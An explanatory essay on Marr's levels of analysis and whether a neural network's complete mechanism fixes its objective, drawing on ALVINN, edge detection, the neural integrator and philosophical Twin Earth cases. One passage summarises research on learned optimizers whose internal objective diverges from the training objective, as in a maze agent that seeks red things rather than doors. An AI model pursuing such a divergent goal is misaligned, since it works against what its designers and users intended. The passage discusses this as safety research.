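# Marr's Levels of Analysis and Whether a Network's Mechanism Determines Its Objective

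## Marr's three levels and four meanings of "objective"

Marr's levels of analysis are a scheme for explaining systems that process information, such as brains and computers. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the scheme in the 1970s with the physicist Tomaso Poggio. They held that a full explanation covers what a system computes and why, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry it out. Artificial neural networks raise a question about how these fit together. These networks consist of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight, and their engineers can read every weight. Suppose someone knew all of a network's weights and could follow every step from input to output. Would they also know the network's objective, or would they have to learn it from elsewhere,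 such as the job the network does or the way its makers trained it?

### The cash register

Marr explained his levels with a supermarket cash register. The top level, the *computational level*, explains what is computed and why. The register computes addition, which takes a pair of numbers to a single number. To explain why it adds rather than multiplies, Marr gave a set of rules that shoppers find fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a basket should leave the bill unchanged. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not affect the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying an item and returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall. These are the mathematical rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr held that together they define addition.

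The four rules don't quite determine addition. A register that cubes each price, adds the cubes and takes the cube root of the sum obeys all four, but it charges about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. If prices are in whole cents, such alternatives can be excluded by adding the rule that an extra one-cent item should raise any bill by one cent. Like the other four, this is a rule about shopping, and Marr counted such rules as part of the explanation of the machine.

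The next level down is the *algorithmic level*, which covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that lead from one to the other. A register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first, and carry when a column exceeds nine. A binary register would add the same prices by different steps. The *implementational level* is the hardware, such as gears in an old machine or transistors in a newer one. A child adding the prices on paper may follow the same decimal algorithm without gears or transistors.

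The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, illustrated this with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. Its mathematics is the same however one calculates it. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use a serial method, the fast Fourier transform, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel optical one. In general, he wrote, the problem determines the computation, the hardware largely determines the available mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both.

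### Why Marr and Poggio separated the levels

The scheme began as a complaint about neuroscience. Marr wrote that physiologists had learned a great deal about single neurons but "deceivingly little about the meaning of the circuits they compose". They described what cells did without explaining it. He was also dissatisfied with some of his own work. His 1969 theory described the cerebellum as a memory for motor skills, and he later remarked that even if the theory was right, it did not show how to program a mechanical arm.

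In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) recalled that he and Marr arrived at an alternative through long discussions in the spring of 1976. They started from a paper on the fly's visual system by Poggio and Werner Reichardt, which distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. The change was significant because an observer can record behaviour without knowing what it is for, but a computational theory has to include that purpose. Marr and Poggio's resulting memo, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four "nearly independent" levels. It had a fourth level because it treated mechanisms such as adders and memories separately from their components, a division that Marr later dropped.

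Marr and Poggio did not claim to have invented the idea. In *Marr's Approach to Vision*, Poggio (1981) credited Herbert Simon and especially Leon Harmon with a similar view. Marr emphasized the top level because he considered it both the most neglected and the most important, whereas Poggio attributed the emphasis to its neglect alone. Both versions of the claim are about what a person needs to understand a system. Either could be true even if the lower levels determined everything at the top level, because a fact can follow from a description that doesn't help anyone understand it.

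### Four things people call the objective

In summarizing the top level, Marr asked for "the goal of the computation", and writers on AI have since interpreted "goal" differently. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, equates the computational level with both the mapping from inputs to outputs and the goal of the system. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place the training objective at this level. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who apply the levels to artificial networks, call the top level "computation/behavior", which brings back "behavior", the word Marr had struck out. What Marr himself meant is disputed, but these are clearly different things, and a network's mechanism might settle one of them and leave another open, so four senses need separate names.

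| Term | Meaning | In the cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computed function | The mapping from inputs to outputs that a system carries out, once somebody has read its physical states as symbols or quantities | Addition |
| Represented goal | A state inside the system that stands for a target and steers its behaviour towards that target | None |
| Training objective | The quantity that a learning procedure increased or decreased while it shaped the network | None, since engineers designed the machine directly |
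| Served task | The job a system does for something in its environment | Charging shoppers the right amount |

A real steering network shows how these can differ. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built a network to drive a vehicle. *ALVINN* describes how the network took in images from a camera and a laser range finder and put out the direction in which the vehicle should travel to follow the road. In one version, a coarse image of 30 by 32 points fed four intermediate units, which fed 30 output units that stood for steering directions. This version had 3,960 connections, which is tiny by present standards.

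The computed function of this network is the mapping from every possible image, including those the camera never supplied, to a steering direction. Its served task was to keep the vehicle on the road. Pomerleau (1991), in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported that the network learned in under five minutes from a human driver's reactions, so its training objective was to match the driver's steering. If the driver had hugged the left-hand kerb, the network would have learned to do the same and still scored very well on that objective.

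On one drive the difference nearly caused a crash. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, the vehicle suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He later found that the network had been using the grass at the roadside to tell the road's direction. Where grass lined the road, steering by the grass produced much the same result as steering by the road, so a score for copying the driver could hardly distinguish them. At the bridge the network still carried out its computed function but failed at its served task.

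The network perhaps had a represented goal in a thin sense, since its output units stood for a direction and the steering gear then moved towards it. But it mapped each image straight to an answer and stored no destination to compare with the vehicle's position. Suppose instead that a delivery cart has a network that records where the loading dock is and picks whichever turn brings the cart closer. That record is a represented goal. The engineers may have trained the network only to copy a driver who always happened to be going to the dock, and the owner wants parcels delivered. If the owner then moves the dock without changing the record, the cart will drive competently to the old location.

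In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made this kind of mismatch a central worry of AI safety. They separated what a designer or training procedure has optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap, in their example, has been optimized to hold water in, because somebody searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself does no searching. They count a network as an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans and scores them against an objective function explicitly represented inside it. They call that function the *mesa-objective* and the criterion that guided the training the *base objective*.

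In the table's terms, a base objective is a training objective, and a mesa-objective is a represented goal that a system pursues through search. A thermostat's setting also represents a target and steers behaviour towards it, but without search. To show how a base objective and a mesa-objective can diverge, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score equally well in those mazes, but not in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

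### What counts as a complete mechanism

A *complete mechanism* is a full description of a system's parts, states, causal rules and algorithm, excluding its history and surroundings. For the steering network, it would include the layout of the units, all the weights, the rule by which each unit responds, and the workings of the computer that runs them. Because it includes causal rules, it also covers what the network would do with images it will never receive. The tendency to swerve at the bridge was therefore part of the mechanism as soon as training stopped, before the vehicle reached the bridge.

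The description leaves out the human driver, the five minutes of training, the road and the people who wanted to travel along it. But it does include the algorithm as well as the physics. It is a separate question whether someone could work out the machine's algorithm from the physics alone.

Because a description of a network's mechanism leaves out its history, it doesn't determine the training objective. If somebody typed the steering network's 3,960 weights into a second computer by hand, the two networks would have the same mechanism, but the second would have no training objective because no learning procedure had shaped it. A mechanism may carry traces of its training, such as the reliance on grass, but these are only evidence about the past, since the same traces could have come about in another way.

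Marr's three levels had no separate place for this history. Poggio later proposed adding learning and evolution as levels above computation, arguing that an account of how a system learns may be deeper and more useful than the details of what it has learned. In a comment printed with that proposal, Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own computational theory, algorithm and mechanism. His arrangement fits the steering case well, with the training objective at the top level of the learning procedure and the trained network as a second system whose top level needs its own account.

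### Fixing a fact and finding it out

The question "Does the mechanism determine the objective?" can be about whether the facts about the mechanism leave only one possible answer, or about whether an investigator who had those facts could work the answer out. The philosopher Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, separated the two with an imaginary man named Karl. He asked what settles Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis said explicitly that he was not asking how anybody could discover these things. He described a mighty knower who works out the psychology from the physics, but only to dramatize a question about which facts determine which.

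Lewis assumed that two Karls who were physically exactly alike could not differ in what they wanted. The corresponding test is whether two networks with the same complete mechanism could have different objectives. If they could, in a given sense of "objective", then the mechanism does not fix the objective in that sense. Lewis also allowed that two interpretations might be equally correct for both Karls. The Karls would then not differ, but there would be no single right answer about what they wanted.

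The physical facts that Lewis granted include Karl's physical history and the light and sound he absorbs, but a complete mechanism includes neither. A reader can therefore accept everything Lewis assumed about Karl and still doubt that a network's mechanism determines its objective.

A network's mechanism often determines its objective without making that objective easy to discover. Hubinger and colleagues state that a mesa-objective "is determined entirely by its internal workings", but this doesn't imply that it would be easy to locate in a large network. Pomerleau had this problem. He had built the network himself and could inspect its weights, yet, according to Scientific American, he found out about the grass only after extensive tests of how the network responded to different images.

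The reverse also happens. Engineers usually know a network's training objective because they chose it, and Ku and colleagues recommend starting from it because it is the part of a system that people already understand. But the engineers know the objective from the system's history, so their knowledge doesn't show that the weights determine it. Nor does a correct guess from the mechanism show that the mechanism alone determines the objective. An engineer who took apart an unlabelled cash register would probably work out that it was for totalling prices, but she would be relying partly on what she already knew about shops.

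## What Marr placed at the computational level

Marr's explanation of the cash register covered both addition and the shoppers' rules that make addition the right operation. Inspecting the register's gears would not reveal those rules. A complete description of the mechanism therefore omits part of the computational level if that level includes the rules, but may omit nothing if it includes only addition. Marr's readers disagree about which he meant and have proposed at least five interpretations. Their dispute is about the function a system computes and the task it serves. It says little about represented goals or training objectives, because Marr's main examples are early stages of vision that store no target, and he did not define the level by how a system came about.

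### Marr's own wording

Marr's posthumous book *Vision* (1982) describes the top level as the level of "what the device does and why". Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had used nearly the same words when he divided the solution of an information-processing problem into two parts. One part states what the system computes and why, and explains the computation's "basis in the physical world". The other specifies an algorithm. Marr did not insist on a particular number of levels, and *Representing Visual Information* uses only two. But once he had paired the what with the why, he kept both at the top level.

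In the 1977 article, Marr repeated his view that the problem determines the computation. His point was that many mechanisms can solve the same problem. This does not settle whether a mechanism determines its objective, because many mechanisms could solve the same problem even if each were compatible with only that problem.

Marr also thought that stating a goal was not enough. "Take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess, he wrote, but hardly describes the computational problem of playing it. He allowed that some problems, which he called Type 2, have no neat computational theory, because many processes act at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". His example was protein folding, in which many forces act on a long chain and only a few matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. He suspected that the way people separate a figure from its background might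 be similar. Such a system would still map inputs to outputs and might do a useful job, but someone who knew its whole mechanism would have no simpler theory to find.

### A filter that finds edges

Marr's interpreters return most often to his theory of how vision finds edges. In *Theory of edge detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) started from an image *I*(*x*, *y*), which gives the light intensity at each point, and asked how a system could mark where the intensity changes sharply.

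The system first blurs the image by replacing each point with a weighted average of that point and its neighbours. The weights follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve *G*, and the blur removes detail much finer than the curve's width. The system then applies the Laplacian, ∇² = ∂²/∂*x*² + ∂²/∂*y*², which measures how the rate of change of brightness is itself changing. A single filter, ∇²*G*, can do both steps. Its output is ∇²*G* ∗ *I*, where *I* is the image and the asterisk means that the filter acts at every point. Finally, the system marks the *zero-crossings*, where the output changes sign.

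A row of brightness values such as 2, 2, 2, 4, 8, 10, 10, 10 shows why this works. The steps between neighbours are 0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0, and the changes in those steps are 0, 2, 2, −2, −2, 0. The changes switch from positive to negative where the brightness rises fastest, between the values 4 and 8.

Marr and Hildreth chose the Laplacian partly because it requires little computation. It responds the same way to edges in every direction, so the system doesn't need a separate calculation for each orientation. They also proposed filters of several sizes, since narrow ones pick up fine detail and wide ones pick up the soft edge of a shadow.

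A zero-crossing is a feature of a filtered image, and Marr avoided calling it an edge because that word suggests a boundary in the world. "We have no right to call these edges," he wrote in *Vision*, unless we can say why. He based his justification on physics. Intensity changes in an image come from changes in the lighting, in how much light a surface reflects, or in the surface's depth or orientation. These changes mostly occur at definite places rather than spreading across the scene like ripples. So if filters of neighbouring sizes have zero-crossings in the same place and at the same orientation, a visual system can treat them as having a single physical cause. Sharp changes in reflected light also often lie along the boundaries of objects, and without that, taking second derivatives would be a poor way to find objects.

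### Readings that stay close to the mechanism

In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel describe what they call the standard interpretation, in which the computational level only states the phenomenon to be explained, and the explanation starts one level down, with the algorithm. For edge detection, the computational-level statement would be that early vision turns representations of light intensity into representations of object boundaries. The philosophers José Luis Bermúdez and William Ramsey have both read Marr this way.

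On this reading, the statement of the phenomenon already includes what the internal states represent, even though the reading seems to leave everything important to the mechanism. If what those states represent depends on the surroundings, so does the computational level. The reading is also a rather weak interpretation of Marr. Shagrir and Bechtel point out that, long before Marr proposed his theories, physiologists had found cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles. If the computational level only recorded such facts, it would hardly count as a theory.

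Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver (2011) proposed that Marr's upper two levels are sketches of a mechanism, which they call "elliptical or incomplete mechanistic explanations" (quoted in Shagrir and Bechtel). On this reading, "the retina takes a second derivative" would stand in for details about cells and synapses, and a researcher who filled in those details would have the full explanation. This reading gives the mechanism a larger role than any other. A complete description of the mechanism would include everything at the computational level, which is itself only a partial description of the mechanism.

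Shagrir and Bechtel reply that Marr was looking outside the system at this level, and the example of the edge detector supports their reading. A description of every synapse in the retina could omit the fact that light tends to change sharply at the boundaries of objects. That fact is about the world outside the retina, so it isn't a missing part of the mechanism. Piccinini and Craver could still be right about how neuroscience ought to explain things, but their proposal has no obvious place for half of what Marr put at the computational level.

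Other philosophers, including Craver in an earlier book, have taken the computational level to describe an ideal competence, which the machinery achieves imperfectly. Marr gave them good grounds for this when he wrote in 1977 that Noam Chomsky's notion of a competence theory for English syntax was "precisely what I mean by a computational theory for that problem". Competence in this sense is what a speaker knows about the grammar of her language, as opposed to what she manages to say when tired or distracted. On this reading, a complete description of the mechanism may not be enough to determine the objective, because a full description of the speaker's brain would predict the sentences she garbles as well as those she gets right, and telling them apart would still require a standard.

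However, the comparison with Chomsky is weaker evidence than it looks. Later in the same article, Marr suggested that English syntax might be a Type 2 problem, with no clean theory of the competence. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, observe that Marr's theories of vision describe the function that the visual system actually computes, though in idealized form. Bayesian models instead start from the function it should compute.

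### The mathematical function alone

The philosopher Frances Egan holds that the mathematics is what matters at the computational level. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she identifies Marr's filter by the description ∇²*G* ∗ *I*, which distinguishes it from other computing devices. The filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or as part of an ear. When theorists add that its states represent edges, they supply what she calls a *gloss*, which helps readers understand how the mathematics relates to vision.

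She gives a second example from a theory of reaching by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise. To grasp a cup, the brain works out where the hand and the cup are relative to the eyes. It subtracts the hand's position from the cup's to get the displacement it needs, then converts the displacement into changes in joint angles. A mariner who knows where his ship and a buried treasure are relative to his home port can use the same vector subtraction to plot a course to the treasure. So knowing that a device subtracts vectors isn't enough to determine whether it guides a hand or a ship.

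Egan's account distinguishes failing to compute a function from failing at the task the function serves. If a shadow in dim light passes for the boundary of an object, the filter has still computed its usual function but has failed at the task of seeing what is there. Pomerleau's steering network likewise kept computing its function while it swerved at the bridge. So once someone has read a mechanism's states as numbers, the mechanism could determine which function it computes without determining which task that function serves.

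Shagrir and Bechtel object that Egan captures what is computed but ignores why. Their objection was aimed at her earlier papers and fits her later position less well. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she includes general facts about the normal environment in the "theory proper", such as that sharp intensity changes at several scales usually correspond to something physical. She leaves out only the claim that the filter's states represent edges. She and her critics therefore largely agree about where the explanation of why comes from.

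### The function and its surroundings

Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on Computational-Level Theories*, argued that the why has the distinct role of explaining why the computed function suits the task. In his view, it does this by showing that relations among the cells resemble mathematical relations among the things the cells represent. He and Bechtel later developed this into an account of the whole computational level. Their clearest example comes from the control of eye movements.

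To keep the eyes on target, the brain needs signals for where the eyes should be, but many of its commands specify how fast they should move. These velocity signals come from the reflex that steadies the gaze when the head turns, from the eyes' quick jumps between objects, and from the smooth pursuit of moving things. A network called the *neural integrator* converts them into position signals. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, the network for horizontal movements appears to lie in two small clusters of cells in the brainstem.

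The conversion is integration in the mathematical sense, which means adding up a changing quantity over time. If *E*(0) is the eye's starting position and *v* is its velocity, its position at time *t* is

*E*(*t*) = *E*(0) + ∫₀ᵗ *v*(*s*) d*s*.

Suppose the eye starts at zero, pointing straight ahead, and turns at 200 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second. It ends up 10 degrees to the side. A network that adds up the velocity signal over the same period also arrives at 10, and it holds that value after the velocity signal stops. The muscles need this lasting output to keep the eye where it is.

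The network integrates its input, just as the position of the eye is the integral of its velocity. Bechtel and Shagrir say that this similarity explains why the network integrates instead of multiplying or factorizing. They explain edge detection the same way, saying that the visual system detects sharp changes in its input because the light from a scene changes sharply at the boundaries of objects.

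The match also helped researchers discover the function. Recordings showed velocity signals entering the network and position signals leaving it. Since position is the integral of velocity, theorists quickly concluded that the network was integrating. This explains how they found the function, but it doesn't show that the eye is what makes the network an integrator. Once a researcher knows which firing rates stand for which numbers, the summing may be visible in the network itself.

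### Whether the match explains the fit

The match is exact for the integrator, but it explains less than it seems to. The eye's position is the integral of its velocity, so any device that gives the right position from the velocity must integrate. Saying that the network mirrors the eye is therefore close to saying that it gets the right answer.

Integration also mirrors many other things. For example, the depth of water in a straight-sided bath is the integral of the rate at which the tap raises it, so the goldfish's brainstem matches the bath as well as it matches the eye. The eye is the relevant match because the network's inputs concern eye movements and its outputs go to the eye muscles. Egan makes the general point that structural matches of this sort are easy to find, and that a state's content depends on how the device uses the state. The match can explain why integration suits eye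 control only after something else has established that controlling the eyes is the task.

A complete description of the brainstem network would leave out the eye, but a complete description of the goldfish would include the eye, its muscles and how the eye's position depends on its velocity. From that description one could work out that integrating the signal keeps the eye steady. So whether the mechanism determines its objective depends partly on what one counts as part of the mechanism. Edge detection is different because the objects an animal sees are outside it, even if one counts the whole animal as the mechanism.

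The match is also much looser for edges. Rumana, in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, points out that zero-crossings correlate only weakly with physical edges even in the actual world. The filter misses rounded edges, where brightness changes gradually, and responds to glare where there is no edge. Shagrir and Bechtel allow for approximation and say that a rule of thumb works when it captures a real relation in the world. This allowance is reasonable, but with it, saying that the function matches the world begins to mean little more than that the function works well enough here.

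Their other main example is stereo vision. To judge depth, the brain has to pair each point in the left eye's image with the point in the right eye's image that comes from the same object. Four dots in each image allow sixteen possible pairs, of which only four are correct. Marr and Poggio proposed that the brain looks for a pairing in which each dot has at most one partner and depth varies smoothly almost everywhere. They justified these rules by noting that a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and that most surfaces are smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. The example strongly supports the view that the why comes from the environment. Facts about objects rule out most of the wrong pairings, although the environment doesn't carry out any pairing for the brain to mirror.

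### Constraints instead of a match

Rumana develops an account along these lines, after raising three objections to the idea that a mechanism suits a task because the same mathematics describes both. First, finding the zero-crossings of ∇²*G* ∗ *I* is one solution to the problem of finding edges, and a description of the problem has to leave room for others. Engineers now tend to solve the same problem with different methods, such as the Canny edge detector. Second, different solutions are best under different limits, so a theorist who looks for a match has to decide which solution to match. Marr favoured the Laplacian because it saves computational effort, which wouldn't matter to a system with unlimited resources. Third, some mechanisms may have no natural mathematical description.

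Rumana also has doubts about edge detection as evidence. Physiologists inferred the retina's task partly from how its cells respond. Marr then inferred the wiring partly from the task. He suggested that a unit could detect a zero-crossing by firing only when two neighbouring cells of opposite types were both active, but he had no direct evidence that the cells were connected in this way. If researchers infer the task and the mechanism from each other, they should expect the two to fit.

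The barn owl avoids this problem because experimenters set its task and other researchers traced the mechanism in detail. An owl sits on a perch in the dark while a loudspeaker plays in front of it. The owl succeeds if its first head turn points its gaze at the speaker, and it usually comes within one or two degrees. It uses the slight delay between the sound reaching one ear and the other. For an owl's head, the direction in degrees is about 0.38 times the delay in microseconds, minus 0.54, so a delay of 100 microseconds puts the speaker about 37 degrees to one side.

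According to Rumana, a mechanism fits a task when its features satisfy the constraints that, if unmet, would prevent it from doing better than chance. Some of these constraints apply to anything that performs the task. To find them, Rumana designs the simplest device that could do what the owl does. It has two microphones with a block of insulation between them, and motors that turn the block. The microphone that the sound reaches first starts a motor, and the other stops it. Any feature this device needs may also be needed by anything else that performs the task.

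Other constraints come from the particular animal. Rumana suggests that the owl has to compress information about direction into a small cluster of cells on one side of the brain, so that the information can pass without interference through a region that handles many competing demands for movement. If the brain can compress and expand the information only gradually, that would explain why the owl's mechanism has ten working parts, six on the way in and four on the way out. Rumana admits that this explanation is speculative, but it illustrates a kind of fit that involves no shared equation.

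Constraints seem to be the better general account. They cover both stereo vision and the cash register, where Marr called the shoppers' rules constraints. They also allow several functions to suit one task, as the register that adds cubes satisfies Marr's four rules. But Rumana has to decide how much of the owl to hold fixed. If every detail of its brain counts as a constraint, then only the actual mechanism was possible, and the explanation becomes trivial. Rumana recognizes this difficulty but does not resolve it.

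The account also presupposes a task. Facing the speaker counts as success for the owl because the experimenters decided that it would. An owl that always turned exactly the wrong way would need an equally orderly mechanism, but it would score zero. Outside the laboratory, nobody has specified what counts as a correct response, and Rumana's definition covers only tasks that an experimenter has set.

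### One explanation with three levels

In *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, Zednik tries to bring Marr's "why" question back into mechanistic explanation. He treats Marr as an early advocate of mechanistic explanation, which he thinks must answer the questions at all three levels. For him, the question at the lowest level is where in the system each operation takes place. Unlike Piccinini and Craver's sketches, his account keeps both the "what" and the "why" of Marr's top level.

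But Zednik accepts that researchers can't answer the "why" question by looking only at the system. They also have to look at its environment, or at a larger mechanism it belongs to, as the neural integrator belongs to the mechanism that moves the eyes. So a mechanistic explanation, in his sense, includes more than the complete mechanism. One can agree with Zednik that explaining a mechanism includes explaining what it is for, and still deny that the mechanism alone determines this.

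| What belongs at the computational level | Does a complete mechanism settle it? |
|---|---|
| The phenomenon to be explained | Only if it also settles what the system's states represent |
| A sketch of the mechanism (Piccinini and Craver) | Yes |
| An ideal competence | Not without a standard for what counts as an error |
| The mathematical function (Egan) | Yes for the computed function, given an encoding; no for the served task |
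| The function and the environmental facts that make it suitable (Shagrir and Bechtel) | It may settle the what, but not the why |
| The function and the constraints it satisfies (Rumana) | No, because the task comes from outside |
| One part of a mechanistic explanation (Zednik) | Only with the surroundings added |

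## The same mechanism in a different environment

Rumana's barn owl had a task because experimenters gave it one. If tasks come from outside, we should be able to change what a mechanism is for without altering the mechanism, and philosophers have invented several cases to test this. Many are modeled on Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. Putnam held that a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth refer to different liquids when they say "water", even though the two people are physically identical.

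### An edge detector among shadows

Suppose a robot steers around rocks using Marr and Hildreth's filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness. On Earth, a dark rock on pale sand produces such a change, and the robot turns away. On another world, the rocks are rounded and match the sand, so their boundaries hardly show, while branches overhead cast crisp shadows on the ground. The edge of a shadow there can produce exactly the same brightness values as the edge of the dark rock did on Earth. The filter marks it in the same way, and the robot swerves around a harmless shadow and runs into a rock.

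The filter's computed function hasn't changed, since it was already defined for images from the shadowy world. But the filter no longer performs its served task, which was finding the edges of objects. An engineer who took the robot apart would find nothing broken, and a botanist who wanted to map the shade could use the filter without changing it.

The same thing can happen to other parts of a visual system. Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) considers a device that works out depth from the differences between the two eyes' images. If light travelled along bent paths, the device would produce the same numbers from the same inputs, but they would not give the depth of anything. Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world of spiky objects, where depth jumps from point to point. Marr and Poggio's rule that depth varies smoothly would no longer pick out the correct pairs of points in the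 two images.

The shadow world's problem also exists on Earth, in a milder form. DiMattina, Burnham and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues* that dividing a scene into surfaces requires telling shadows from surface boundaries.

### Visex and Audex

The relevant environment can also be inside the head. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, retells a case from the philosopher Martin Davies (1991). The Visex, a part of one creature's visual system, computes features of visible surfaces from the differences between the two eyes' images. The Audex, a part of another creature's auditory system, is physically identical to the Visex but computes properties of sounds. Swapping the two parts would not change either creature's behavior.

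Davies nevertheless concluded that the parts differ computationally. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computational theory of the Visex is about Visexes as parts of visual systems, and a theory of the Audex is about Audexes as parts of auditory systems.
2. The states of the Visex represent visible things, and the states of the Audex represent sounds.
3. A computational theory classes states partly by what they represent.
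4. Therefore the Visex and the Audex have different computational states, although they are physically identical.

Egan denies that computational theories classify states by what they represent. She holds that the two parts are computationally the same because they perform the same operations on the same symbols, and that this is why nobody would notice the swap. But the swap alone does not refute Davies, who stipulated that the parts were physically identical and so would expect them to be interchangeable. He could say that the surgeon turned an Audex into a Visex by moving it, much as a carpenter turns a door into a table by laying it on trestles.

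Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, takes a position between them. He argues that one physical system can carry out several formal operations at once, depending on which of its physical states count as the same symbol, and that a theory of vision uses only the operation that underlies seeing. The physical facts alone therefore do not determine which operation is the system's computation, and Shagrir concludes that what the states represent helps to determine it. A Visex and an Audex could then differ computationally, but only if seeing and hearing relied on different operations.

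A critic could reply that both parts carry out all the operations and that theorists merely pick the one that interests them. Shagrir answers that small physical differences between people's brains would then put their visual systems in different computational classes, so no theory of vision could cover everyone. This answer isn't fully convincing, because a theory can describe what two brains share without denying that each also has its own features. The dispute hardly matters for the served task, since the Visex helps its owner see and the Audex helps its owner hear whichever computation a theorist assigns to them.

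### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes an American soft-drink machine with a device that tests coins. When a quarter drops in, the device normally enters a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Sometimes the machine accepts a metal slug or rejects a quarter. According to Dennett, these count as mistakes only because the people who designed, own and use the device intend it to detect quarters. Without those intentions, it could equally be a detector of quarters and certain slugs.

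Now somebody ships the device to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines couldn't tell the two apart. The argument is short:

1. The device responds to every object in Panama exactly as it did in the United States.
2. Accepting a US quarter was correct in the United States but is a mistake in Panama.
3. Therefore the device's responses do not determine which of them are mistakes.

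Dennett expected his opponents, including the philosophers Jerry Fodor and John Searle, to accept the argument about the vending machine, but they disagreed with him about people. Suppose Jones travels to another planet and sees an animal that looks like a horse but belongs to a different species. Dennett's opponents held that there is a fact about whether Jones is thinking of a horse or of the local species. Dennett thought people were only more elaborate versions of the coin detector, so there need be no deeper fact about what Jones means. One can accept the argument about the vending machine without taking a side on Jones.

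The device's history matters as well as its location. Dennett says that if the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the device because it could detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though detecting quarter-balboas would become its function as soon as somebody recognized that it was useful for this and began using it that way. The machine, the coin and the country are the same in both cases, and only the reason for the move differs.

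### Burge, Segal and Egan on Marr's theory

The coin detector has owners who can say what it is for. Eyes have no owners in this sense, and Marr's theory of vision became the test case in a dispute over whether psychologists class mental states partly by a person's surroundings. In 1986 the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that Marr did. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, sets out Burge's argument in seven steps, which can be shortened to these:

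1. Marr's theory treats visual states as representing things.
2. What a visual state represents depends on the physical things that normally cause it.
3. The same events in the eyes and brain could have had different normal causes, in a world with different objects or optical laws.
4. In that world, the states would represent different things, though nothing inside the person was different.
5. Marr's theory classes some visual states by what they represent.
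6. Therefore the theory can class the states of two physically identical people differently.

Burge's two people each live successfully in their own world. If an animal's ancestors had always lived among the shadows and used them to find shelter, Burge could say that its visual states represented shadows. But if the animal had just arrived from Earth, its visual states might still represent the boundaries of objects and be wrong most of the time.

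Gabriel Segal argued against the claim that normal causes determine what a visual state represents. He thought the states have a less specific content, which would be the same in both worlds. One of Burge's examples involved thin shadows and cracks of the same size, and Segal coined the word "crackdow" to cover both. According to Egan, Segal held that what a state represents is closely tied to what the next stage of processing uses. If that stage treats cracks and shadows alike, that is a reason to say the state represents crackdows in both worlds. Egan objects that such contents would have to include every possible normal cause, and that these long lists of alternatives would explain no more than an unlabelled feature of the image already does.

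As evidence, Burge pointed out that Marr relied on facts about the environment when deciding what visual states represent. Francescotti (1991), in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, objects that scientists can use such facts to discover what a state represents without making them part of what the state is. He imagines psychologists who believe that the brain alone determines what an animal's visual states represent, but who still have to find out which features of the world the animal can reliably detect. Francescotti claims only that Marr's method leaves open whether the environment helps determine what visual states represent, and his example shows this.

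In *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success*, Morton accepts that the environment helps determine the content of the visual system's rules, but stresses that the rules operate the same way whether their output is true or false. He adds that misperception is possible only if a state keeps its content when its normal cause is absent. This is a good reason to think that a passing shadow doesn't change what the filter represents, but a weaker reason to think that the content would be the same in a world where the normal cause had always been a shadow.

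Egan herself challenges Burge's starting point, since on her reading what the states represent is not part of Marr's theory. She also argues that if someone moved to a world where her visual states represented different things, Marr's theory would still be true of her. Her positive argument, from the 1992 paper, is this:

1. A computational theory identifies a system's states by grouping physical states into symbols, without regard to what the symbols stand for.
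2. Two physically identical systems allow exactly the same groupings.
3. Therefore two physically identical systems are computationally identical, wherever they are.

People study vision to answer questions about the environment, such as how an animal judges the distance of a branch. To answer them, theorists have to describe some of the visual system's states as representing distance, and that description may be false in a different environment. The content that theorists assign to a computation can therefore change with the environment even though the computation stays the same.

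Christopher Peacocke objected that if computation ignores what states represent, a computational theory can't explain how a person comes to be in a state that represents something. Egan replies that the explanation needs both the computation and facts about the environment. The visual system would compute the same function anywhere, but "only in some environments would its doing so enable the organism to see". This seems right as an account of the served task. Egan's argument is more vulnerable to Shagrir's objection. Two identical systems may allow the same groupings, but that doesn't establish which grouping a theory of either system should use.

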